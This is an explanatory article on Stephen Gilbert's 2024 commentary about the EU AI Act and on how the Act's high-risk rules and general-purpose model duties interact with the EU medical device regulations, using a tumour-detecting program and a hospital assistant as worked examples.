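# Stephen Gilbert on the EU AI Act and medical devices

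## Gilbert's 2024 commentary and the laws it discusses

The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence in every sector of the economy, including medicine. Stephen Gilbert published a short commentary on it, *The EU passes the AI Act and its implications for digital medicine*, in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* on 22 May 2024, before the Act came into force on 1 August. Gilbert (2024) argued that Europe needed such a law, but that nobody could yet tell how it would affect digital medicine. He was still hopeful, provided that the bodies in charge of the Act reacted quickly and flexibly to problems.

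Gilbert wrote his commentary while lawyers were still checking the wording of the AI Act. It appeared on 22 May 2024, one day after the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted the Act. The European Parliament had approved the text on 13 March. The final version came out in the Official Journal, the EU's register of laws, on 12 July, according to European Sources Online, a guide to EU documents.

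Gilbert has been professor of medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden since March 2022. He was previously a director of clinical evaluation in industry, according to the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health's *We welcome Stephen Gilbert as Professor for Medical Device Regulatory Science*. He is also an editor of the journal that published the commentary. TU Dresden's *npj digital medicine (Journal)* entry lists him as the journal's News and Views Editor from 2024. In the declaration of interests for *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* (2023), by Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues, he said that he advised Ada Health, which makes a symptom-checking app, held share options in the company, and had consulted for four other firms. These ties to developers are relevant when weighing his concerns about innovation.

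### Device law and the AI Act

Two EU regulations of 2017 govern medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers devices in general, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Device Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood. Software can be a medical device without any hardware. It counts as one if its intended purpose, meaning the use the maker states for it, is to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict or treat disease. For example, an app that charts a user's sleep for general interest becomes a medical device if the maker sells it for detecting sleep apnoea.

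The MDR and the IVDR both grade products by risk. The MDR's classes run from Class I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to Class III, the highest. *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* (Busch, Kather and colleagues, 2024) gives bandages as an example of Class I and implantable pacemakers as an example of Class III. The IVDR's classes run from Class A (laboratory instruments) to Class D (tests for highly contagious pathogens such as Ebola).

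Before a device goes on sale, it has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law. For most Class I products, the maker does this alone. From Class IIa upwards, the assessment usually has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The EU has no single agency that oversees devices as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does in the United States, so the number of notified bodies and their workload largely determine how quickly new devices reach patients.

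Neither regulation deals explicitly with AI. The AI Act does, and it too works by grades of risk. On the European Commission's *AI Act* page there are four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, one of which lawmakers added in 2026. Social scoring is on the list, as is emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk.** Companies may sell these systems only if they meet strict requirements. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and markets it, has to manage its risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can supervise and stop it. Most AI-enabled medical devices that need a notified body fall here.
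- **Limited risk.** Transparency duties apply. Users of a health chatbot, for example, must learn that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and most other software face no strict requirements.

The Act's bans have little effect on medicine. Busch and colleagues point to exceptions for emotion recognition on medical grounds and for lawful psychological treatment. The Act also sets some duties for deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally. If a company sells a hospital a program that analyzes scans, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.

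The AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning that it spans all sectors, while the MDR and IVDR are vertical laws, written for one sector. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device has to obey both kinds, and most of what Gilbert found unclear follows from that.

### The case for a horizontal law

Many people in the healthcare AI industry disliked the whole idea of an AI Act. According to Gilbert, they thought the EU could have adapted the MDR and IVDR to AI instead. Their objection is understandable, because a device maker already manages risks, writes technical documentation and goes through a conformity assessment under the MDR, and the AI Act requires all three again in its own terms. Busch and colleagues expected this overlap to raise costs for most medical AI products and to hurt small and medium-sized companies the most.

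Gilbert took the other side, writing that AI is "transversal and horizontal in its reach". He gave two examples from his earlier work. First, software in a medical device may come to adjust a drug treatment to each patient at the bedside. The program and the drug would then in effect form one treatment, although the EU regulates devices and medicines under different laws. Second, the MDR does not apply to fitness watches and wellness apps, because they have no medical purpose. But their sensor data can increasingly flow into medical AI in real time, and then the boundary between regulated and unregulated products starts to look artificial.

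These examples show AI crossing the borders between sectoral laws, but they are weaker evidence that the AI Act was the remedy. The Act leaves device law and medicines law in place and adds to them, and a wellness app with no medical purpose will usually face only light duties under it. A horizontal law can supply one set of definitions and a common minimum for risky AI in any sector. This is more useful when many products straddle two sectors, as Gilbert evidently expected. He considered the dispute settled, writing that which side had been right was a question for "the dustbin of history", so he did not argue the point at length.

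He was more concerned about innovation. He listed the Act's three aims as uniform rules for a single European market, trustworthy AI centred on people, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. One law could achieve all three, he thought, though not easily. To him, the "trillion-euro question" was whether it could also promote innovation, because Europe's future as a developer of new AI depended on the answer. Support for innovation is also among the Act's purposes named in the first recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law's aims) of Parliament's text of March 2024, which circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (March 2024).

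Gilbert wrote that the combination was possible but that earlier EU laws on medicine and digital health had fallen far short of it. He cited his own 2023 article for this criticism.

### Gilbert's earlier view: the MDR as a warning

Gilbert wrote the 2023 article with five co-authors, drawing on British workshops about how the UK should regulate medical AI after Brexit. They treated the MDR as a case study in how regulation can damage innovation. They attributed the worst harm to the system for applying the rules. The MDR demanded more of manufacturers, but there were too few notified bodies and the IT systems were not ready. Companies therefore faced requirements they could not meet, and products disappeared from the market or never reached it.

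EU legislators responded by proposing extra time for older devices, up to the end of 2028 for those in the lower risk classes. As Gilbert and colleagues noted, this did not address the approval of new devices, including innovative AI products, and would at best help them indirectly by easing pressure on the notified bodies. The article also reports that companies had begun to seek approval in the United States before Europe. Gilbert and colleagues called that evidence anecdotal, and much of their other evidence came from trade surveys, position papers and press reports. The article makes a good case that the bottleneck existed but gives little evidence of its size.

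Gilbert and his co-authors explained the EU's situation as the result of a cycle. Weak oversight allows harm, as with the implant recalls and illegal implant manufacture that preceded the MDR. The public then demands strict rules, which cause shortages, and the shortages bring pressure to loosen the rules again. To break the cycle, they proposed that legislators treat a regulation somewhat as regulators treat a device: assess its risks in advance, have an independent body examine it, monitor how it performs in use and investigate its failures. They admitted that this might not have saved the MDR, because its success depended on enough organisations choosing to go through an arduous approval process to become notified bodies, and nobody could have predicted how many would.

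Gilbert and colleagues were wary of the AI Act, which was still a draft. Notified bodies had warned that it could cause the same shortage of capacity. A legal report for the Dutch government had found the draft incompatible with many aspects of the MDR and IVDR. Gilbert and colleagues agreed that the regulation of AI-enabled medical devices had gaps, but wrote that these were "not best addressed through new legislation". They set out three alternatives: updating the MDR, perhaps at the review planned for 2027; issuing binding technical specifications under it; or writing guidelines for AI-enabled devices. They thought flexible guidelines suited the young industry better than binding specifications.

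Thirteen months later Gilbert called the AI Act essential. His commentary cites the 2023 article twice, both times on other points, and does not explain the change. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because the 2023 article asked how to regulate AI-enabled medical devices, which a vertical law can do, whereas his 2024 examples concern AI that falls between sectors. He also had co-authors in 2023, and by May 2024 Parliament had voted. His diagnosis of the old rules stayed much the same, though his remedy changed. In an interview with HealthManagement (2023), he said that much existing regulation had grown up around implants, without AI or even modern software development in mind. Someone who read only the commentary would not guess that Gilbert's position had recently been close to that of people who wanted the MDR adapted.

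### Why the implications were unclear

Gilbert gave three reasons for his uncertainty. One was the Act's ambiguous wording. It requires attention to risks to "fundamental rights" as well as to health and safety, and he could not tell whether the term covered only the rights of the person affected, usually the patient, or also those of the staff who use the system.

Gilbert also wrote that the Act often states an objective and leaves the detail to later standards, guidance and national law. For example, data sets must be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". A company that trains a program on 100,000 scans cannot tell from that phrase how many wrong labels are too many until a standard sets a limit.

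The remaining reason was the fit between the Act and the device regulations. The negotiators knew about this problem. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2024) required the Commission to write guidelines on how the Act relates to existing product laws, including the MDR and IVDR, but did not settle the question itself.

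In August 2024, after the final text was published, Busch and colleagues still judged the Act's concrete effect on medical AI unclear. They cite Gilbert on the relation between horizontal and vertical law, so their agreement with him there is not independent evidence. They also found other problems. For instance, the Act applies to companies outside the EU if people use the "output" of their AI systems inside it, but it does not define "output".

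Gilbert also divided the uncertainties into "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Known unknowns are obvious gaps in the text. His main example was the regulatory sandbox, a time-limited setting in which a developer tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The Act requires national authorities to set these up, but in 2024 nobody knew what form they would take. Unknown unknowns are problems that the legislators did not anticipate and in many cases could not have. Gilbert expected many of these because the Act is so broad and healthcare AI changes so fast. The two categories overlap somewhat, because he predicted that many of the surprises would come from the Act's uncertain intersections with existing laws, which he had already named as a known difficulty.

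Gilbert wrote that the Act could protect people and promote innovation "if (and only if)" its governance structures showed intelligence, flexibility and speed. He meant the European Commission, its new AI Office, the committees that write guidance on medical software under the MDR, and the courts. He urged the Commission not to pause after the "victory" of passing the law. His condition was demanding, given what he had written about notified bodies a year earlier. The MDR had run into trouble because the institutions were not ready when the duties arrived, and his hopes for the AI Act now depended on institutions too, some of which were only just being set up.

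### The definition of AI

The definition of AI had been one of the difficult points in the negotiations, but it was settled by the time Gilbert wrote. It mattered in medicine because much medical software is simple. The Commission's draft of April 2021 defined AI so broadly that, as Gilbert read it, it covered many decision programs that people do not ordinarily call AI. Under that draft, the Act might have covered a calculator that uses a fixed formula to work out a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function.

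The negotiators narrowed the definition of an AI system. According to the January note from the Council of the European Union, they brought it closer to the work of international organisations, notably the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries. They also clarified that it excludes simpler software running on rules defined only by people. Article 3 of the published Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

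Whether a program counts as an AI system depends on whether it "infers". Recital 12 of the text that Parliament adopted lists machine learning and approaches that draw inferences from encoded knowledge as techniques that qualify. A program that learned to spot tumours from labelled scans is therefore an AI system, but the dose calculator is not. An expert system is harder to classify, because doctors defined its many medical rules but the program combines them to reach conclusions about a new patient. The Commission has since published guidelines on the definition, as the compromise required.

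Gilbert described the result as "more conventional" and did not object to it. However, he presented a phrase about deriving models or algorithms from data as the definition, when it comes from the recital that explains the definition.

### The commentary against the text of the Act

Gilbert's timetable matches the law as Parliament passed it. The duties for general-purpose models were to apply one year after the Act came into force, most of the Act after two years, and the high-risk duties for products such as medical devices after three. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties.

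Gilbert described the Act as having 85 articles and 14 annexes, on about 250 pages. The published Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, as does the 13 March text he cites as his source. His figures fit an earlier draft better. The last article in the January compromise text is numbered 85, and a consolidated version leaked that month ran to 258 pages, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. Even that draft had more than 85 articles, because the negotiators had inserted extra ones under numbers such as 29a and 82a. Gilbert did say that the text was not final, and his argument does not depend on the count. Still, article numbers in early commentaries are worth checking against the published law, since they may differ.

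A more substantial difference concerns ethics. Gilbert's table of new responsibilities for developers and deployers begins with "mandatory requirements" to observe six principles: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. These come from guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. Recital 27 of the Act describes them as "non-binding" and encourages companies to take them into account in voluntary standards and codes of conduct. Recitals do not create legal duties in any case. The early draft does not explain this discrepancy, because the March text of the Council of the European Union document already contained the word "non-binding". The recital also lists a seventh principle, accountability, which Gilbert leaves out.

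Several of the principles have binding counterparts elsewhere in the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must ensure human oversight (Article 14), accuracy and robustness (Article 15), sound data governance, including checks for bias (Article 10), and clear information for deployers (Article 13). Environmental sustainability, however, appears in Article 95 as a subject for voluntary codes. Gilbert's table is therefore roughly right about what the maker of a high-risk diagnostic program must do, though it gives the wrong legal reason. It would mislead the maker of a low-risk wellness app, because it presents six principles as mandatory when the Act mostly just encourages them for such apps.

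## A diagnostic program under two laws: high-risk classification and the MDR

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that marks suspected tumours on scans, and a radiologist checks the marked spots. Because the program is intended for diagnosis, it is a medical device and the MDR applies. The company also has to work out whether the program is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, which depends almost entirely on its risk class under the MDR.

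### From risk class to high-risk status

Rule 11 of the MDR determines the class of most software. A program is in Class IIa or higher if it provides information that people use to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. It is in Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A missed tumour could have any of these consequences, so the company and its notified body might disagree about the class. Their disagreement would not affect the program's status under the AI Act, because the company needs a notified body in all three classes.

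The classification also stays the same when a radiologist makes the final decision, because the program still supplies information for it. Software outside the rule's specific categories falls into Class I, but in practice only a small share does. German device industry associations complained about this in BVMed's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2025), a letter to the federal economics ministry. The Commission has since proposed a new Rule 11, which is not yet law.

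Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or it is a safety component of such a product. The MDR and the IVDR are both on the list.
2. That product needs a conformity assessment by a third party, which for medical devices means a notified body.

The tumour program meets the first condition because the software is itself a device, and the second because of its MDR class, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. Being high-risk does not raise its MDR class. Two groups of member-state representatives, the AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), confirmed this point in joint guidance in June 2025 (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025).

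The term "safety component" matters when the AI is part of a larger device. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, Eglovitch (2026) reports a lawyer's example of a safety component, AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump. A feature in the same pump that only predicts when the hospital should reorder supplies would probably not qualify.

In July 2026 EU legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). One of its recitals explains that an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it operates inside a regulated product. Components that serve only convenience, efficiency and similar ends no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Aboy, Minssen and Vayena, 2024) was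 too broad in treating even a minor AI sub-component as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. The amendment does not help the maker of the tumour program, because the program is the device itself and not a component of one.

### What the AI Act adds to the MDR

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, but they will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The comparison below follows MDCG 2025-6 and Aboy and colleagues.

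| AI Act | What the MDR already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Continuous management of risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights, including those from biased data |
| Article 10, data | Reliable clinical data that represent the intended patients | Quality rules for training, validation and testing data, and checks for bias |
| Article 11, documentation | A technical file on the software's design, architecture and risks | Details of training methods, main design choices and computing resources |
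| Article 12, records | Identifiers that make the device traceable through the supply chain | Automatic logs of events while the system runs |
| Article 13, transparency | Instructions on purpose, operation and limitations | Information that lets the hospital interpret the output, including accuracy levels |
| Article 14, human oversight | Safe design and fewer errors in use | Design features that let people supervise the system and intervene |
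| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Evidence of performance, and IT security | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data |

The two laws differ, for example, in their rules on data. Suppose the company trained a version of its program for mammograms mostly on images of women over 60. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, in which tumours are harder to see, so the program may miss more of theirs. The MDR already requires clinical data that represent the intended patients, and a good clinical study would probably reveal the problem. Article 10 of the AI Act applies earlier, requiring the company to examine the training data for such gaps and take steps to correct them. The MDR, for its part, requires a clinical evaluation, a term that does not appear in the AI Act's requirements.

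Beyond these seven articles, the company needs a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for developing and checking its products. The MDR requires one too, but Article 17 of the AI Act has its own list of at least thirteen elements. Both laws also require the company to monitor the program's performance after the sale. Under the AI Act, this monitoring must cover, where relevant, the program's interaction with other AI systems, such as one that drafts the radiologist's report from the marked scan.

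The program has to meet the requirements of both laws, but the company goes through only one assessment. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, it follows the MDR's procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The company can keep one technical file for both laws and expand its existing quality management system. The MDR's sampling rules still apply, so for many Class IIa and IIb devices the notified body examines the files of representative products only.

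### Products with a different result

Few AI products in medicine are clearly in Class I. The newsletter OpenRegulatory describes a Class I example from the MDCG's guidance on software, an app that turns selected symbols into spoken language for people with conditions such as cerebral palsy. The newsletter's author doubted that the app was a medical device and found the example of little practical use. If the app contained AI, its maker could still certify it without a notified body, so it would not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

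For an AI-based blood test, the IVDR applies instead of the MDR. The IVDR puts tests for cancer screening and diagnosis in Class C, including a program that looks for signs of cancer in a blood sample. Such a program needs a notified body and is high-risk under the AI Act. The same is true for Classes B and D and for sterile products in Class A.

A hospital may develop a tumour-marking program and use it only in-house, without involving a notified body, if it meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR, including that no equivalent device is on the market. According to MDCG 2025-6, such a program is not high-risk under the AI Act, although it does the same job as the commercial one and can miss the same tumours. High-risk status here depends on the assessment procedure, not directly on the danger to patients. The two groups acknowledged the possible risks and promised further guidance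 on in-house devices.

Emergency triage systems, which help decide which patients need treatment first, can also be high-risk through Annex III, a separate list of high-risk uses under Article 6(2). Most are probably also medical devices that need a notified body, in which case the Annex I rules take precedence. A triage system that is in Class I, or is not a medical device, could still be high-risk through Annex III.

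A tool that only sorts a hospital's incoming letters by department is the easiest case. It has no medical purpose, so it is not a medical device, and its task is not on the Annex III list.

### The commentary's account of Annex III

Gilbert described the system differently in his 2024 commentary. In a table of difficult points in the negotiations, he placed the definition of high-risk AI in Annex III and applied it to any healthcare AI "used in relation to diagnosis or therapy", including software that only suggests options for a clinician to consider. According to the table, the negotiators then softened the definition with exemptions for AI that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects departures from earlier decision patterns or prepares for an assessment.

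Under the published law, however, the tumour program is high-risk because of Article 6(1) and Annex I, not Annex III. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces Annex III from the Official Journal, and the title ties it to Article 6(2). The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Its health entries concern access to public healthcare, the pricing of health insurance and emergency triage. It has no general entry for diagnosis or therapy.

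The exemptions in Article 6(3) do not cover the program either, because they apply only to systems classified as high-risk under Annex III, not to those classified under Article 6(1). The letter from BVMed supports this reading, since the associations would have had no reason to ask legislators to extend the exemptions to Annex I if medical devices already benefited. The Digital Omnibus did not include this change. Even for Annex III systems the exemptions are narrow, since a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health, which is roughly what a triage system does.

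A manufacturer could make an expensive mistake by relying on Gilbert's table. For example, a simpler product that moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list, without marking tumours, provides information for diagnostic decisions, so it is probably in Class IIa or higher and therefore high-risk. A manager who had read the table might consider the product exempt because sorting scans sounds like a preparatory task. To avoid high-risk status, the company would need a product whose intended purpose is not medical or that fits into Class I.

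The route also determines who checks the product. Providers of most Annex III systems assess conformity themselves, without a notified body, but must register the system in an EU database. A public hospital must usually assess such a system's impact on fundamental rights before deploying it. Neither this registration nor the impact assessment is required for a device that is high-risk only through Annex I.

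As Gilbert warned, the high-risk definition includes many systems whose suggestions clinicians revise heavily in practice, although it does so because of Rule 11, not Annex III. The problem is more serious than his table suggests, because the exemptions he presented as the compromise do not cover devices.

### Gilbert's rule of thumb

By January 2025 Gilbert was basing his advice on device classes. Clinical Trials Arena reported his talk at a Munich conference on medical device trials, where he told companies using machine learning that if their product was Class IIa or higher, "you're definitely under the AI act", and if it was not, "you're almost certainly not".

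This rule works well for commercial diagnostic software, provided that "under the AI Act" means "high-risk", but it has exceptions in both directions. A Class IIb device may contain an AI feature that is not a safety component, and a hospital's in-house program is not high-risk whatever its class. Some Class I devices, such as those with a measuring function, need a notified body. For blood tests, the class names also have to be changed, because the IVDR uses different ones. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), including Gilbert, put the rule more carefully in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. They linked high-risk status to the involvement of a notified body, which is "usually" necessary from Class IIa upwards.

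The second half of the rule is more misleading because a low risk class exempts a product from the high-risk requirements but not from the AI Act. MDCG 2025-6 states that the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50 apply to every device class. The disclosure duty for chatbots therefore covers Class I apps too, and the maker of the app that turns symbols into speech may have to mark the audio as artificially generated. Companies also have to support AI literacy among their staff, regardless of device class. A small firm could easily overlook these duties after hearing that it was "almost certainly not" under the Act.

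### How much extra work is it?

Gilbert told the same audience that companies familiar with the MDR could expect "more of the same". He saw more emphasis on data transparency and a more explicit focus on fairness, but no fundamentally different process. He still advised companies to start at once, because they would have to build new standards and guidance into their quality management as these appeared. In March 2026 he went a little further, telling Medical Device Network that a responsible company with a quality management system was "likely already doing most of the things that the AI Act required".

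There is some support for this. Aboy and colleagues observed from the research literature and open-source projects that many medical AI developers already followed good technical practice. The law firm Taylor Wessing recommends adding the new requirements to a company's existing quality system and technical files instead of building a parallel structure. Each of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act has at least a partial counterpart in the MDR.

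Industry associations, by contrast, argued from the same similarity that the MDR already contained the essentials of human oversight, so Article 14 risked regulating it twice. One of them, BVMed, also asked whether a hospital would have to appoint a supervisor for each AI system, although German law and internal hospital rules already settle who is responsible for a device. It was also unclear whether the supervisor had to be a doctor or could be a trained nurse or technician.

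Aboy and colleagues explained why the overlap is likely to burden small companies most. Two requirements may look alike but differ in meaning, and a start-up rarely has a large regulatory team to work out the difference.

The article Gilbert co-wrote in November 2026 is closer to these complaints than his interviews were. In it, Freyer and colleagues wrote that overlaps between the MDR and other laws, such as the AI Act, had increased development and approval costs and lengthened reviews by notified bodies. They did not estimate the AI Act's share, which would be hard to isolate while the Act's high-risk requirements are not yet in force. The five authors include an employee of the device maker Philips and a lawyer from a private firm, so the article does not represent Gilbert's view alone.

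The two positions can be reconciled, because Gilbert was talking mainly about what companies do and the associations about what they have to prove. A company that has tested its tumour program for bias for years may need little new engineering, but it must still document those tests in the terms of Article 10 and have a notified body check them. The closest overlaps between the two laws therefore require the least new work on the product but the most repeated paperwork. The legislators seem to have accepted part of this complaint. A recital in the European Parliament and Council regulation describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", yet the same regulation empowers the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where a product law offers equivalent protection.

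Human oversight is disputed. Gilbert told Medical Device Network that Article 14, which covers it, was "completely needed" and that some aspects of transparency required stronger rules than the MDR contains. If he is right, the AI Act may add few requirements to the MDR, but some of them matter to patients. His claim is limited to responsible companies that already have a quality management system, so it offers little reassurance to a hospital spin-off that is selling its first product and has to learn both laws at once. Neither Gilbert nor the associations gave figures for the extra cost, so the size of the burden is a matter of judgement.

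### What official guidance has settled

MDCG 2025-6 answered the basic questions of classification and procedure. It has a table showing which device classes lead to high-risk status, and it confirms that one assessment and one technical file can cover both laws. BVMed complained that it mostly repeated the legal texts without interpreting them. That criticism is fair on the harder questions but a little harsh on the classification table, which gives most manufacturers a quick answer. The guidance is not binding and was presented as a first set of answers.

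Suppose the company updates its tumour program every year by retraining it on new scans. Under the MDR, a significant change can require a new assessment. The AI Act has its own concept, "substantial modification", and the guidance leaves open how closely the two concepts will match until the Commission publishes guidelines. In the meantime, the company can describe planned changes in its original application, and if the notified body accepts them, they do not count as substantial modifications. This could cover the yearly retraining, but not an unplanned extension from lung tumours to liver tumours.

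The permitted level of errors in training data is also still undefined. The guidance repeats the Act's wording and leaves the details to future guidelines and standards.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026). The European Commission published a draft on 19 May, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It confirms that both conditions of Article 6(1) must be met and that the AI Act builds on the risk classes in product law. It also counts false negatives, such as missed tumours, among the failures that can make AI inside a larger device a safety component. The draft predates the Digital Omnibus, but the new legal definition of a safety function closely follows the draft's explanation.

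The associations had asked for medical examples that would distinguish safety components from other AI. The part of the draft on Annex I instead sets out a general method for all sectors, from toys to aircraft, and leaves more specific guidance for later. It also covers only classification and does not explain how manufacturers of high-risk programs can comply.

In May 2026, after a pilot project with two start-ups, German authorities tried to fill some of this gap by publishing a roadmap of the requirements the AI Act adds to those in the MDR. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026) describes the roadmap. The authorities warned that it could not replace an evaluation of each product. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how makers of products such as medical devices can comply with both laws while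 keeping the burden low.

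## General-purpose AI models used in medicine

The maker of the tumour program states one purpose for it, and most of the maker's legal duties follow from that purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, so a hospital can use the same model to correct the grammar of a discharge letter and to suggest a diagnosis.

Gilbert's 2024 commentary covers general-purpose AI models mainly in one sentence and one row of a table. He wrote that negotiations over generative AI and foundation models (an older name for general-purpose AI models) slowed the Act in November 2023. He found the controversy understandable because the technology had advanced so fast. He summarised the compromise as giving the AI Office and national authorities special surveillance duties when such AI can serve "(even one) high risk purpose".

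### The 2023 dispute and the provision Gilbert meant

The negotiators disagreed about whether to regulate the models themselves or only what companies build with them. Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, such as adversarial testing before release and external audits afterwards. On 10 November the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy rejected these rules, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an opinion piece that blames lobbying by AI companies. The three governments preferred "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. They wanted the law to focus on general-purpose AI systems and their uses, as Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported.

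The opinion piece's objection was that this would shift the cost of compliance from the largest AI companies to the many smaller firms and public agencies, including hospitals, that adapt their models. In December the negotiators provisionally agreed to keep some duties for model developers, including publishing a summary of training content, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

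Gilbert gave no article number for the surveillance duties, but he almost certainly meant Article 75(2). In the amended text on the European Commission's web page *Article 75*, this paragraph covers general-purpose AI systems that deployers can use directly for "at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". It is narrower than his summary suggests, because national authorities must cooperate with the AI Office on an evaluation only if they have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act. The paragraph also places no duty on developers.

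Gilbert's account of general-purpose AI models is thin because it omits the larger part of the compromise, the duties of the companies that develop them. His timetable lists "developers and deployers of general-purpose AI systems", but the duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models.

### What the Act requires of model providers

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can integrate it into many different systems. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and a phone app that sends users' questions to GPT-4 and displays the answers is a system. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this amount of computation is typical for training models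 with about a billion parameters.

Every provider of such a model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* lists:

- to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for the authorities;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
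- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The second duty matters most for medicine, because a device maker that builds on someone else's language model has to show under Article 10 that its data are sound, even though it did not choose the model's training data. The model provider must describe the type and origin of those data and how it curated them, but the device maker still learns much less about them than the maker of the tumour program knows about its own scans.

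Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb above. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not belong in the group.

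The definition of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes harm to public health that can spread at scale. But the threshold is based on computing power rather than medical danger, so a small model trained only on patient records could be dangerous in a clinic and still fall far below it.

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

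### When a company that builds on a model becomes a provider

Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) becomes a provider of the model only if this takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, far more than any hospital would use to train the model on its own letters.

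It is much easier to become the provider of a high-risk *system*. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company or hospital becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

The original provider then has to help. Since the amendments of July 2026, this explicitly includes disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing where relevant. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that does not want medical customers can therefore easily avoid this duty, although it must still provide the model documentation under Article 53.

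### From discharge letters to diagnoses

Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose assistant from the company that developed the underlying model. At first, doctors use it only to tidy the wording of discharge letters. This is not a medical purpose, so the assistant is not a medical device. The hospital is a deployer, and the company has the duties of a model provider.

A year later the hospital connects the assistant to its patient records, writes instructions for it and tells doctors to use it to suggest diagnoses. The model has not changed, but the hospital has given the tool a medical purpose, which makes it a device. If the MDR's in-house exemption applies, the tool is not high-risk, like an in-house tumour program. The hospital loses the exemption if it supplies the tool to another hospital that is a separate legal entity.

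| Use | MDR | Model company under the AI Act | Hospital under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying letters | Not a device | Duties as model provider | Deployer of a system that is not high-risk |
| Suggesting diagnoses, in-house exemption | Device; the hospital is responsible for safety and performance | The same model duties | No high-risk duties |
| Suggesting diagnoses, also supplied to other hospitals | Device, Class IIa or higher; needs a notified body | The same model duties, and usually help for the hospital | Provider of a high-risk system, with full requirements from August 2028 |

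The company's duties for the model are the same in every row because they do not depend on what the hospital does with it. Everything else depends on the intended purpose. According to Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, the provider's own statements also determine that purpose under the AI Act.

In a fourth case, a doctor at a hospital with no such tool pastes a patient's record into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a diagnosis. The chatbot might give word for word the same answer as the tool, but it is probably not a medical device, because its maker never stated a medical purpose. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for clinical decisions, even though their developers say people should not.

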